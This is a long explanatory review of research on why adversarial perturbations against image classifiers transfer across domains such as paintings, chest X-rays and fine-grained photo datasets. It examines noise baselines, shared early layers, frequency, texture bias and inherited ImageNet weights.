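# Why Adversarial Perturbations Transfer Across Image Domains: Early Features, Frequency and Texture

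## What cross-domain transfer is and what might explain it

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, usually too faint for a person to notice, that makes an image classifier give the wrong label. Attackers compute it with a network they can inspect, and it often misleads other networks too. Sometimes it even misleads networks trained on a different domain, which is called cross-domain transfer. A domain is a kind of image with its own statistics and labels, such as photographs of birds, street-number digits or chest X-rays.

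Cross-domain transfer can be strong in one domain and weak in another, and an explanation has to account for both. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, trained a network to add perturbations to images. For training they used only ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million everyday photographs in 1,000 categories, and VGG-16, a classifier trained on ImageNet. They then ran the network on a set of bird photographs and gave the results to a classifier that tells 200 species apart. The classifier's accuracy fell from 87.35% to 32.74%, although the attack had used none of its training images or labels and had never queried it. The same attack reduced the accuracy of a classifier of street-number digits only from 96.03% to 90.44%.

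### How an attack works

The attacker inspects one network, the surrogate model (here VGG-16), to mislead another, the target model (here the bird classifier). The perturbation budget (ε) is the most that any pixel may change on a scale of 0 to 255. The bird attack had a budget of 10, so a pixel of value 120 could end up between 110 and 130.

The basic attack uses the surrogate's gradient, which shows whether slightly increasing each pixel's value would raise or lower the classifier's error. The attacker nudges each pixel in the direction that raises the error, recomputes the gradient and repeats, staying within the budget. This nearly always works against the surrogate but often fails against other networks, even within one domain. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than a hundred attacks, tested this method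 with ResNet-50, a common ImageNet classifier, as the surrogate. ResNet-50 misclassified 99.6% of the perturbed images, VGG-16 misclassified 36.5%, and a vision transformer, which has a quite different design, misclassified 7.5%. The survey ranks transfer across domains as harder still, because the task and the meaning of the images both change.

That recipe produces a separate perturbation for each image. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that changes the predictions for most images it is added to. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) built such patterns by going through a set of images one at a time. Whenever the current pattern failed to change an image's label, they added the smallest extra change that did, then shrank the total back to the permitted size. They stopped once the pattern fooled a target share of the images.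 *Fast Feature Fool* (2017) computed patterns from the network alone, without any images, and reported that these fooled networks trained on other data equally well.

A perturbation generator is a network that turns any input image into an adversarial one in a single pass. During training, the surrogate's weights stay frozen. Each step sends an image through the generator, clips the output to the budget, feeds the clean and altered images to the surrogate, and adjusts the generator to increase the difference between the surrogate's two responses. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) introduced this approach for attacking unseen domains, with generators trained on paintings, comics and chest X-rays. Zhang, Li and colleagues compared the responses at a middle layer of the surrogate instead of its final output, because they expected middle layers to hold general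 features that other networks also have.

### Why a fooling rate needs a noise baseline

The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes when the attacker adds the perturbation. Some papers instead report the classifier's accuracy after the attack. The fooling rate can differ from the drop in accuracy because an image that the classifier already mislabelled can count towards the fooling rate but cannot lower the accuracy further.

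Fooling rate and accuracy loss are hard to interpret without a noise baseline, which is the same measure taken with random noise of equal budget. Suppose a perturbation fools model A on 30% of images and model B on 20%, while random noise fools A on 28% and B on 1%. The perturbation's design then adds 2 points on A and 19 on B. Model A's 30% mostly reflects its fragility to noise, so it is almost no evidence of transfer.

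Real baselines vary about that much. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* reports that Gaussian noise with a budget of 10 changed 23.59% of the predictions of VGG-19, a close relative of VGG-16, and 17.05% of those of DenseNet-121, another ImageNet classifier. With a budget of 32, it changed 61.07% of VGG-19's predictions. In *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022) found that random patterns fooled one chest X-ray classifier on only 0.4% of images. Sometimes the gap between an attack and its baseline is too wide for random noise to explain. On the CaffeNet network, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fooled 85% of images with their universal pattern and 10% with random patterns of the same overall size.

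The tables in *Beyond ImageNet Attack* have no row for random noise. Noise alone could explain the fall of under 6 points on digits, though it is very unlikely to explain the fall of nearly 55 points on birds.

### From edges to object parts

Most of the networks in these experiments are convolutional. A convolutional network applies small grids of weights, called filters, at every position in the image. At each position, it multiplies the pixels under the filter by the weights and adds up the products. For example, a filter with the weights −1, 0 and 1, applied along the pixel row 10, 10, 10, 200, 200, 200, gives the outputs 0, 190, 190 and 0. The output is nonzero only where dark meets light, so this filter detects edges. The network learns the weights of its filters during training.

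The next layer applies its filters to the outputs of the one before, so it can respond to combinations of edges, such as corners, stripes and simple textures. The network also shrinks the grid between some layers, so each later filter covers a larger piece of the original picture. In the late layers, some responses track object parts, such as a wheel or a beak, and the final layer turns these responses into a score for each label. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) review earlier work and note that researchers disagree about how much networks depend on this build-up to whole shapes.

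The sum inside a filter also shows why a computed perturbation has more effect than random noise of the same size. Suppose a filter covers three by three pixels over three colour channels, and each of its 27 weights is 1 or −1. If an attacker shifts every input value by 10 in the direction of its weight's sign, the output changes by 270. If the shifts of 10 go in random directions, most of them cancel, and the output typically changes by about 52 (10 times the square root of 27). This gap is wider for larger filters.

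### Frequency bands

An image also splits up in a way that has nothing to do with any network. The Fourier transform rewrites it as a sum of waves, from slow ones that make up smooth shading (low frequency) to fast ones that alternate from pixel to pixel (high frequency). A frequency band is a range of these waves. Four pixels are enough to see the split:

| Row of pixels | Average | Slow part | Fast part |
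|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth ramp: 0, 10, 20, 30 | 15 | −10, −10, 10, 10 | −5, 5, −5, 5 |
| Checkerboard: 0, 30, 0, 30 | 15 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −15, 15, −15, 15 |

Adding the average and the two parts gives back the original row. Both rows have the same average and range, but the ramp has 80% of its variation (measured as a sum of squares) in the slow part, while the checkerboard has all of its variation in the fast part. Blurring a row by replacing each pixel with the mean of itself and its right-hand neighbour turns the ramp into 5, 15, 25, which is still a ramp. The same blur turns the checkerboard into 15, 15, 15, which removes the pattern completely.

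The perturbation budget does not limit frequency. A change of 10 per pixel can be a broad shadow across the picture or a pixel-level checkerboard. To find out which frequency band matters, researchers can remove one band from a perturbation and test whether the rest still fools the target.

### Three proposed causes and a rival

One proposed cause is that networks trained on different domains have similar early layers. A convolutional network has to detect edges, colour changes and simple textures whatever images it learns from, so networks from distant domains may end up with similar filters near the input. A perturbation that disrupts those filters' responses in the surrogate would also disrupt them in the target, and every later layer would then work from corrupted input.

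According to the frequency explanation, networks trained on quite different data can have different filters and still be sensitive to the same frequency band. A perturbation with enough energy in that band will therefore fool them more or less regardless of its exact pattern.

A third proposal is texture bias, a tendency to classify images by local surface pattern when the pattern conflicts with the overall shape. A network with this bias classifies an aeroplane outline filled with clock texture as a clock. A perturbation that spreads a foreign texture over an image could mislead any network with the same bias.

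A competing explanation is that the target model inherits weights from a network similar or even identical to the surrogate. People who build specialised classifiers often take a network already trained on ImageNet and fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on their own images, instead of starting from random weights. If this fully explains cross-domain transfer, then it is ordinary transfer between closely related models, and the change of domain has little to do with it.

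Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021), in *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness*, argue that fine-tuned networks inherit non-robust features in particular. A non-robust feature is a pattern that helps predict the label but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. Formally, let the label y be 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and let f(x) be a number that the network computes from image x. The feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is non-robust if the average turns negative when an attacker can add to each image the worst perturbation within the budget. For example, a faint grain that brightens certain pixels by 3 in cat photographs and darkens them by 3 in dog photographs predicts the label perfectly. A budget of 10 is enough to reverse the grain, but not the outline of an ear with a contrast of 100. Any of the four causes could operate through non-robust features, but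 they differ in why two networks would have the same ones.

In their pure forms the causes make different predictions:

| Cause | Best surrogate layer to attack | Band that carries the effect | Does it fool a target trained from scratch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar early layers | Early, perhaps middle | Whichever bands the common filters respond to | Yes, if the target's own data produced similar filters |
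| Frequency | Any layer that yields the right frequencies | One band, and transfer ends without it | Yes, if the target is sensitive to that band |
| Texture bias | Early to middle, where texture responses are strongest | Mostly high | Yes, unless the target relies on shape |
| Inherited weights | The layers that fine-tuning changed least | None in particular | No more than noise does |

The right-hand column is the sharpest test, because only the inherited-weights explanation predicts that transfer will fail there. Results so far are mixed. Zhang, Sang and colleagues computed a universal pattern on an ImageNet network and found that it clearly harmed fine-tuned targets but barely affected targets trained from scratch. Minagi and colleagues made universal patterns from natural photographs that fooled medical classifiers trained from scratch well above the noise baseline, though less than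 they fooled fine-tuned ones. But the second experiment used the medical classifiers' own gradients, and only the photographs came from another domain, so it is a weaker test of transfer from a separate surrogate.

### Why the causes are hard to tell apart

The layer and frequency predictions separate the causes much less well. Burgert and colleagues define texture as repetitive patterns, high-frequency local variation and fine surface detail, and one way they check that a filter has removed texture is to measure how much high-frequency energy remains. By that standard, an experiment that removes high frequencies also removes much of the texture, so a drop in transfer would fit both explanations. Networks also detect fine local detail in their early layers, so an attack on those layers disturbs texture even if it wasn't designed to.

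Nakka and Alahi (2025), in *NAT*, found this overlap in existing attacks. They examined two generators trained to disrupt a middle layer of VGG-16, the first from *Beyond ImageNet Attack*. Both drew nearly the same circular texture on every image. The second hardly changed about 424 of the layer's 512 channels, and the channels it changed most all responded to circular textures. The designers aimed at general features but in effect built a texture attack, whose success is consistent with either cause.

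Building a stronger attack also does little to show why perturbations transfer, because attacks improve for many reasons. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), another survey, gives the usual reading, that highly transferable attacks exploit fundamental vulnerabilities rather than weaknesses of particular models. On that reading, a researcher who suspects some cause can design an attack around it, beat the older attacks and count the gain as support. But in the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, adding momentum to the basic recipe, so that each step keeps part of the direction of earlier steps, raised success against VGG-16 from 36.5% to 57.9% with the same surrogate, target and budget. Momentum only steadies the search and isn't based on any theory about early layers, frequency or texture. In the same benchmark, some published methods failed to beat established baselines under equal conditions,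 so some reported gains may not even be real.

The choice of attack can also change which cause seems to matter most. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) tested 60 networks that detect faked media, using 3,540 ordered pairs of surrogate and target for each attack. Transfer rose when the two networks shared an architecture and when they shared training or pre-training data. Under one attack the exact architecture mattered most, and under another the data did. Experiments are more informative when they keep the attack fixed and change one thing at a time, such as whether the target started from ImageNet weights.

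## Generators trained on paintings, comics and chest X-rays

*Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, by Muzammal Naseer and colleagues, includes a test with a chest X-ray classifier as the surrogate and classifiers of everyday photographs as the targets. The fooling rates are far below the paper's headline figure of about 99%, which comes from attacks between ImageNet classifiers. The X-ray classifier also started from ImageNet weights, so even this test does not fully separate the two domains.

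### The generator and its loss

The generator outputs a whole new image, which can differ from the original by any amount. Clipping then moves each pixel whose change exceeds the budget to the nearest permitted value.

Training aims to raise the surrogate's error on the clipped image, and the usual measure of that error is cross-entropy. The surrogate gives each label k a score, a(k) for the clean image and a′(k) for the altered one. If y is the correct label, the cross-entropy of the altered image is

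−log [ exp(a′(y)) / Σ exp(a′(k)) ]

where the sum runs over all labels. Naseer and colleagues replaced each score with its change from the clean image, and called the result relativistic cross-entropy:

−log [ exp(a′(y) − a(y)) / Σ exp(a′(k) − a(k)) ]

Suppose the surrogate has three classes, dog, cat and car, and gives a clean dog photograph the scores 8, 2 and 1. The generator's changes to the image turn these into 5, 4 and 1. Ordinary cross-entropy is only 0.33, because dog still has the highest score. Relativistic cross-entropy is 5.13, because the dog score fell by 3 while the cat score rose by 2.

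The two losses differ most at the start of training. On the clean photograph, the surrogate gives dog a probability of 99.7%, and the size of the ordinary cross-entropy gradient with respect to the dog score is 0.003. The size of the relativistic gradient is 0.67, and with ImageNet's 1,000 labels it would be 0.999. The generator therefore gets a strong signal even from images that the surrogate classifies with high confidence. The method doesn't need true labels, which most paintings lack, because the surrogate's prediction for the clean picture can replace them.

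Naseer and colleagues measured the gain by training generators on paintings, with ResNet-152, a deeper version of ResNet-50, as the surrogate. The relativistic loss raised the fooling rate from 79.21% to 86.95% on VGG-16 and from 66.45% to 75.21% on DenseNet-121, with similar gains on two other targets. They attribute the improvement to a "contrastive" signal that does not depend on the kind of picture the generator is trained on. But the surrogate and all four targets were trained on ImageNet, so the comparison only shows that the loss helps transfer between ImageNet classifiers.

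A supplementary experiment split ImageNet into two sets of 500 categories and trained networks from scratch on each. Perturbations from generators trained with the relativistic loss also transferred better to unseen categories, though the images were still everyday photographs. As with momentum, a stronger gradient can improve an attack without explaining why perturbations transfer.

### Unfamiliar pictures with an ImageNet surrogate

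Most of the attacks in the paper use an ImageNet classifier as the surrogate, and only the generator's training pictures come from elsewhere. One generator trained on about 80,000 paintings and another on about 50,000 comics images. With VGG-16 as the surrogate and a budget of 10, the paintings generator fooled VGG-19 on 98.97% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, and the comics generator on 99.56%. VGG-19 is essentially VGG-16 with three more layers. Against ResNet-152, which has a different design, the rates were 47.90% for paintings and 58.18% for comics. At a budget of 16, with another ImageNet classifier (Inception-v3) as the surrogate, the paintings generator reached about 99% on targets of other designs, including a variant of ResNet-152.

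In all these tests the surrogate and the target learned from the same photographs, so none of this is cross-domain transfer as defined above. The results do show that an attacker can fool a model without pictures from its domain. A generator trained on ImageNet, again with VGG-16 as the surrogate, fooled ResNet-152 on 52.64% of images, between the results for paintings and comics. The choice of training pictures can still matter. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, the fooling rate was 53.02% for ImageNet pictures and 40.98% for paintings.

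The abstract also lists medical images among the sources of the 99% figure. But in the paper's tables, generators trained on medical images reach a fooling rate of at most 40.81% at a budget of 10.

A reviewer for NeurIPS 2019, which accepted the paper, noticed that the classifier had labelled all the adversarial examples shown as "jigsaw puzzle", an ImageNet category. The reviewer asked whether features in paintings are biased towards that category, and what kinds of features transfer across domains. The generator may have learned from its ImageNet surrogate a pattern that ImageNet classifiers in general mistake for jigsaw pieces. An X-ray classifier has no jigsaw category, so a generator trained against one would have to work in some other way.

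### An X-ray classifier as the surrogate

The X-ray classifier in the test is CheXNet, a DenseNet-121 that detects pneumonia. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017), in *CheXNet*, trained it on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. Naseer and colleagues used it as the surrogate for three generators, trained on paintings, comics and about 10,000 chest X-rays. They then altered the ImageNet validation images with each generator and gave them to three ImageNet classifiers. The table gives the fooling rates in per cent, with the excess over random noise, in percentage points, in brackets:

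| Target | Budget | Random noise | Paintings | Comics | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 10 | 23.59 | 47.12 (+23.53) | 48.47 (+24.88) | 40.81 (+17.22) |
| ResNet-50 | 10 | 18.06 | 31.52 (+13.46) | 33.69 (+15.63) | 22.00 (+3.94) |
| DenseNet-121 | 10 | 17.05 | 29.00 (+11.95) | 31.81 (+14.76) | 20.53 (+3.48) |
| VGG-19 | 32 | 61.07 | 87.08 (+26.01) | 87.90 (+26.83) | 88.12 (+27.05) |
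| ResNet-50 | 32 | 47.21 | 69.05 (+21.84) | 71.91 (+24.70) | 62.17 (+14.96) |
| DenseNet-121 | 32 | 39.90 | 63.78 (+23.88) | 71.85 (+31.95) | 59.49 (+19.59) |

The X-ray column is the strictest test, since its generator was trained on no photographs or drawings. At a budget of 10, it has a substantial effect on VGG-19 but very little on the other two targets. On ResNet-50, noise alone accounts for more than four-fifths of the fooling rate. An excess of 3 or 4 points over noise is small, but with 50,000 test images it is too large to be due to chance in which images were chosen.

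The excess is much larger at a budget of 32, and the fooling rates of about 88% and 72% in the paper's conclusion come from that budget. But a change of 32 is an eighth of the full pixel range, and noise alone accounts for more than half of each rate.

The noise baseline may also be too low. Gaussian values cluster around zero, so Gaussian noise that stays within 10 probably changes a typical pixel by less than a clipped perturbation, which can reach the limit across much of the image. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) used a stricter control in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*. They randomly shuffled the pixels of each adversarial perturbation, which destroys the pattern but keeps the total amount of change the same. An excess of 17 points would probably remain with this kind of control, but an excess of 3 or 4 might disappear.

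Transfer was weaker when the surrogate came from another domain. The paintings generator with ResNet-152 as its surrogate fooled DenseNet-121 on 75.21% of images, 58.16 points above noise. With CheXNet as the surrogate and the same training pictures, target and budget, the margin over noise was 11.95 points, about 80% less. On VGG-19 the margin fell by about 62%, from 62.29 points to 23.53. Some of this drop may be due to the surrogates' different tasks, since a generator learns to change disease scores when trained against CheXNet and object labels when trained against ResNet-152.

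### CheXNet's ImageNet weights

Rajpurkar and colleagues built CheXNet from a DenseNet-121 already trained on ImageNet. They replaced its final layer, continued training all the layers on X-rays, and normalised the X-rays with the mean and standard deviation of ImageNet's pixels. Naseer and colleagues say their attack worked "without having any knowledge of data distribution or label space". That is true of the pictures used to train the generator, but the surrogate was trained on the same photographs as the targets.

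How much this matters depends on how much the training on X-rays changed the ImageNet network. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) studied this kind of change in other networks fine-tuned on retinal photographs and chest X-rays. The lowest layers' responses changed least during fine-tuning. They also compared pairs of trained ResNet-50s, using a similarity score on which 1 is a perfect match. Two networks fine-tuned from the same ImageNet weights scored 0.865 at the first layer, against 0.647 for two that had started from different random weights. In the last block of layers the scores were 0.313 and 0.276, so the common starting point made little difference there.

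CheXNet therefore probably kept many of the edge detectors learned from ImageNet, while its later layers probably changed much more. *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (2022) also found that transferred weights tend to stay close to their starting values. But networks adapted more of the inherited layers when they had more training data, and CheXNet had roughly 100,000 training images, which is a lot for a medical task.

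If CheXNet had been trained from scratch instead of from ImageNet weights, its early filters might have been quite unlike those of an ImageNet classifier. Raghu and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on retinal photographs, and it did not appear to learn Gabor filters, the striped edge detectors typical of ImageNet networks. When they started the same network from ImageNet weights, training on retinas erased some of its Gabor filters. In large networks, the first-layer filters stayed close to their starting values, even when those were random. CheXNet's ImageNet weights would matter less if it would have learned similar edge detectors without them, and the result would then support the idea that all convolutional networks develop similar early layers.

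Starting from the same weights also seems to make networks behave alike. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) found that networks fine-tuned from the same weights make similar mistakes, while networks trained from random weights make different ones. Bortsova and colleagues tested the effect on attacks directly, using chest X-ray classifiers as both surrogates and targets. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one. When the surrogate and target had the same design and both started from weights pre-trained on ImageNet, the attack cut the target's AUC from 0.78 to 0.31. When both started from random weights, it cut the AUC from 0.75 to 0.48. The effect was reversed for images of lymph-node tissue, where pre-training had not improved accuracy.

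Comparing the three targets can't isolate the effect of inherited weights. If those weights fully explained the CheXNet results, DenseNet-121 should be the easiest target, because it has CheXNet's design and CheXNet may have started from its exact weights. At a budget of 10, however, it shows the smallest excess over noise of the three targets, whichever pictures the generator learned from. At a budget of 32, it overtakes ResNet-50 in every column and VGG-19 in the comics column, though VGG-19 has less room to rise. Noise fools VGG-19 more easily than the other targets, so part of its large excess may be general fragility.

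A direct test would repeat the attack with a CheXNet trained from random weights. This would require training new generators, because the paper's code page, *Pytorch Implementation of "Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations"*, offers pretrained ones for four ImageNet surrogates but none for CheXNet. The nearest existing evidence comes from Minagi and colleagues, who tested transfer in the opposite direction, from photographs to X-rays, and used the target's own gradients. On 22.2% of images, their pattern made from ImageNet photographs fooled an X-ray classifier that had been trained from scratch.

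Naseer and colleagues conclude that different architectures, and even distinct domains, share an adversarial solution space, meaning that similar perturbations work on all of them. Their CheXNet results support the narrower claim that some perturbations transfer to ImageNet networks from a network that was itself pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on chest X-rays. It remains unknown whether perturbations would also transfer from a network that had never been trained on photographs.

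### Perturbations from images with little texture

Naseer and colleagues remark that chest X-rays have little texture, which they call an important feature for deceiving ImageNet models. Perturbations learned from X-rays are still more effective than random noise. This seems to count against texture bias as the only cause of transfer, since X-rays should then be poor material for an attack.

The premise is doubtful, though. Raghu and colleagues point out that many medical diagnoses depend on small variations in local texture, such as the white, opaque patches that indicate pneumonia. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* that rich biological textures make some medical images easier to attack. Their three datasets included chest X-rays, although they do not specifically describe X-rays as rich in texture.

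A perturbation also need not resemble the generator's training images, because the generator is trained to produce whatever pattern changes the surrogate's scores. CheXNet's early layers probably still responded to the edges and simple textures of ImageNet photographs, so a generator trained on smooth grey images could learn to produce a strong texture.

The fooling rates fit a texture explanation at least as well. With CheXNet as the surrogate and a budget of 10, paintings and comics gave a larger excess than X-rays on all three targets. But the painting and comic sets were also five to eight times as large as the X-ray set, and X-rays have no colour, so texture, set size or colour could account for the gap.

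### Smoothing and longer training

Some targets in the paper were networks trained partly on adversarial images to make them harder to fool, a method called adversarial training. Naseer and colleagues found that two changes to the attack had opposite effects on these networks and on normally trained ones.

The first was Gaussian smoothing, a form of blurring. They smoothed the generator's raw output over a window of three by three pixels and then clipped it to a budget of 16. The surrogate was a normally trained Inception-v3, and the targets included two versions of another ImageNet network, Inception-ResNet-v2:

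| Training pictures | Smoothing | Normally trained target | Adversarially trained target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | No | 99.8% | 64.8% |
| Paintings | Yes | 97.6% | 75.9% |
| ImageNet | No | 97.5% | 36.4% |
| ImageNet | Yes | 90.5% | 68.9% |

Smoothing weakened the attack by a few points on the normally trained network and strengthened it by 11 to 32 points on the adversarially trained one. Larger windows weakened the attack on both networks.

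The second change was longer training. With each pass through the paintings, the generator got better at fooling the normally trained network and worse at fooling the adversarially trained one. Naseer and colleagues therefore trained for ten passes when attacking normally trained networks and stopped early when attacking adversarially trained ones. They conclude that the two kinds of network rely on different features.

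Frequency may connect the two results. The generator produces fairly smooth patterns early in training and adds strong local detail later. If normally trained networks are more sensitive to fine detail and adversarially trained networks to broader patterns, smoothing and early stopping would both favour attacks on the adversarially trained networks.

The smoothing test does not cleanly remove a frequency band, however, because it smooths the generator's output image and not the perturbation. Suppose a row of pixels in the original is 100, 120, 100, 120, and the smoothed output is 110 throughout. The perturbation is the output minus the original, or 10, −10, 10, −10, which is the highest frequency a row of pixels can contain. It is within the budget, so clipping does not change it. The surrogate and all the targets in these tests were also ImageNet networks, so the results are not direct evidence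 of which frequencies help a perturbation transfer from one domain to another.

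## An ImageNet generator tested on seven other datasets

In *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, Zhang and colleagues reversed the direction of the CheXNet test. They trained generators on ImageNet photographs, with ImageNet classifiers as surrogates, and used them to attack classifiers trained on seven other datasets. With VGG-16 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 10, accuracy fell by more than two-thirds on some targets and by about a twentieth on one.

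Three of the datasets are fine-grained, meaning each one's labels are subtypes of a single kind of object: bird species (CUB-200-2011), car models (Stanford Cars) and aircraft variants (FGVC Aircraft). The other four are coarse-grained, with labels that differ more. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have tiny photographs of animals, vehicles and other everyday things, STL-10 has somewhat larger photographs of animals and vehicles, and SVHN has street-number digits.

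### Disrupting a middle layer

The generator has the same architecture as the one Naseer and colleagues used, and clipping again enforces the budget. The difference is in the loss. Let f(x) be the list of all the responses at one layer of the surrogate when it receives image x, and let x′ be the altered image. Training lowers the cosine similarity of the two lists:

cos(f(x′), f(x)) = f(x′) · f(x) / (‖f(x′)‖ ‖f(x)‖)

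Suppose the layer has three responses, and a clean image produces 3, 4 and 0. If the altered image produces 6, 8 and 0, the similarity is 1, because the proportions are the same. If it produces 0, 0 and 5, the similarity is 0. Scaling every response by the same factor therefore doesn't lower the similarity. The generator has to suppress the responses that the clean image causes and produce others in their place. The loss uses no labels, so it doesn't refer to ImageNet's categories.

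The layer that Zhang and colleagues attacked in VGG-16 is about halfway through the network, although they describe the attack as disrupting "low-level features". It is the third of five pooling layers (which shrink the grid) and comes after seven of the 13 convolutional layers. Each response there depends on a patch of 44 by 44 pixels, which is big enough for a texture or a small object part and bigger than a whole CIFAR image. Their appendix calls the layer they attacked in ResNet-152 a middle layer.

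They also tested two additions to the basic attack. Random normalisation imitates datasets with other brightness and contrast. Before the surrogate receives an image, with pixel values on a scale of 0 to 1, this step changes it to

RN(x) = σ · (x − μ′) / σ′ + μ

Here μ and σ are ImageNet's usual mean and standard deviation, while μ′ and σ′ are random values centred on 0.50 and 0.75. The surrogate's own normalisation subtracts μ and divides by σ, so its first layer receives (x − μ′)/σ′. A red value of 0.714 normally becomes 1.00, but with μ′ at 0.50 and σ′ at 0.75 it becomes 0.29. The surrogate's weights do not change, but the generator has to work on images with about 30% of the usual contrast.

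The other addition, domain-agnostic attention, concentrates the attack on the main object. At each position in the layer, it averages the responses of all C channels:

A = |Σ fᵢ(x)| / C

It then multiplies the responses to both images by A before computing the cosine similarity. Because the weight applies to both images, if A is 3 on a bird and 1 on the sky behind it, a product of responses on the bird counts nine times as much as one on the sky. Zhang and colleagues chose this average because some single channels respond to the wrong part of the picture. On a photograph of a car, the average from VGG-16 looked much like the average from a classifier trained on car models. They found this surprising, but it would be less so if the car classifier had started from ImageNet weights.

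### Accuracy before and after

The table gives accuracies in per cent for the basic version of the attack, with VGG-16 as the surrogate. The gradient attack is the standard iterative method, run for 100 small steps on the same surrogate with the same budget. The target models for birds, cars and aircraft are ResNet-50s.

| Dataset | Image size | Labels | Clean | Gradient attack | Generator | Share of accuracy lost to generator |
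|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 32 × 32 | 100 | 74.27 | 48.02 | 22.47 | 69.7% |
| Aircraft | 448 × 448 | 100 | 92.23 | 84.88 | 28.92 | 68.6% |
| Birds | 448 × 448 | 200 | 87.35 | 80.65 | 32.74 | 62.5% |
| Cars | 448 × 448 | 196 | 94.35 | 87.45 | 39.61 | 58.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | 10 | 93.78 | 79.63 | 57.38 | 38.8% |
| STL-10 | 96 × 96 | 10 | 77.59 | 74.32 | 69.45 | 10.5% |
| SVHN | 32 × 32 | 10 | 96.03 | 94.66 | 90.44 | 5.8% |

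Zhang and colleagues also attacked two larger networks, SENet-154 and SE-ResNet-101, on each fine-grained dataset. Both were harder to mislead than ResNet-50. The average loss across the three networks was 50.7% for aircraft, 44.9% for birds and 36.0% for cars. Retraining the generator from five other random starts changed the results little, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 points on the coarse-grained datasets and at most 1.9 points on the fine-grained ones.

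The choice of surrogate mattered much more. The car classifier kept 66.34% accuracy with VGG-19 as the surrogate and 39.61% with VGG-16, although the two have almost the same design. The differences among birds, cars and aircraft in the table are therefore weak evidence about the datasets themselves. The gap between those three and SVHN or STL-10 is much more stable.

In this table, the classifiers for the four datasets with at least 100 labels lost the most accuracy, and those for the three datasets with ten labels lost the least. A classifier with more labels has more that are similar to each other, such as two species of sparrow, so a smaller disturbance can change its answer. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain the same kind of tiny photograph, but the classifier with 100 labels lost nearly twice as large a share of its accuracy as the one with ten. A large part of a domain's apparent vulnerability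 may therefore come from how finely its labels divide it. But the number of labels can't explain why the CIFAR-10 classifier lost almost four times as large a share as the STL-10 classifier, because both have ten.

With VGG-16 as the surrogate, random normalisation strengthened the attack on all four coarse-grained datasets, but only by 1.7 to 4.6 points. On the fine-grained datasets, it lowered the average accuracy from 51.07% to 43.17%, and attention lowered it to 40.65%. Attention weakened the attack on SVHN by 1.2 to 1.9 points with every surrogate. A map that finds the main object in an ImageNet photograph may not find the important parts of a digit, so this kind of attention isn't fully "domain-agnostic".

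### What the gradient attack suggests about noise

Zhang and colleagues did not measure the effect of random noise, so the gradient attack is the closest thing to a baseline in their tables. Its perturbations tend to be specific to the surrogate and may affect an unrelated network little more than noise would.

The CIFAR classifiers look fragile by this standard. The gradient attack reduced accuracy by 35% on CIFAR-100 and 15% on CIFAR-10, but by only 7% to 8% on the bird, car and aircraft datasets. If much of the damage to the CIFAR-100 classifier was due to general fragility, CIFAR-100 should not rank first for transfer. The generator lowered its accuracy by 26 points more than the gradient attack did, compared with 48 points more for birds and cars and 56 for aircraft.

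Those further losses are hard to attribute to noise. Both attacks had the same budget, so the pattern of the perturbation must matter as well as its size, at least on the CIFAR and fine-grained datasets. The comparison is imperfect because the gradient attack may change the average pixel by less than the generator does and probably transfers a little itself. On SVHN and STL-10, where the generator's advantage was under 5 points, the shuffled perturbations that Bortsova and colleagues used as a control would be a better test.

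SVHN's digits were the hardest images to attack, even though their lower contrast should have made them easier. The standard deviation of SVHN's pixel values is about half of ImageNet's, so a change of 10 is about twice as large relative to the variation in the picture.

### Which layer transfers best

Zhang and colleagues also trained generators against shallow, middle and deep layers of each surrogate. Shallow and middle layers generally gave better transfer to other datasets, while deep layers gave better transfer between ImageNet classifiers. With ResNet-152, the best layer was at the end of the first of its four main stages for coarse-grained datasets and at the end of the second for fine-grained datasets. A layer at the end of the fourth stage worked better within ImageNet. They conclude that low-level features are more alike across domains than high-level features.

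That fits both the early-layer explanation and texture bias. Inherited weights could also produce the fine-grained result, since Raghu and colleagues found that fine-tuning changes the lowest layers least.

Image size may also explain why the best layer differs. A response at the end of ResNet-152's first stage depends on at most 35 by 35 pixels, about the size of a CIFAR image. A response at the end of the second stage can depend on up to 155 by 155 pixels. A generator trained against the later stage may therefore learn larger patterns, which fit in a 448 by 448 bird photograph but are too large for a CIFAR image 32 pixels wide. Testing on CIFAR images enlarged to 224 pixels, with classifiers trained at that size, would show whether the shallow layer still works best.

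An attacker with no information about the target's domain could not make this comparison. Nakka and Alahi point out that attacks on middle layers need held-out models at least once to find the best layer. Zhang and colleagues also used the target datasets to compare settings for random normalisation. They did not train their generators on the target images, but the results of this comparison helped guide the design.

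### Inherited weights and similar architectures

The fine-grained targets have more in common than their narrow subject. Zhang and colleagues trained all of them with Destruction and Construction Learning (DCL), which shuffles patches of training images so that the network has to attend to local detail. This training could make a classifier more sensitive to a foreign texture. The targets also use the same image size and normalise images with ImageNet's mean and standard deviation.

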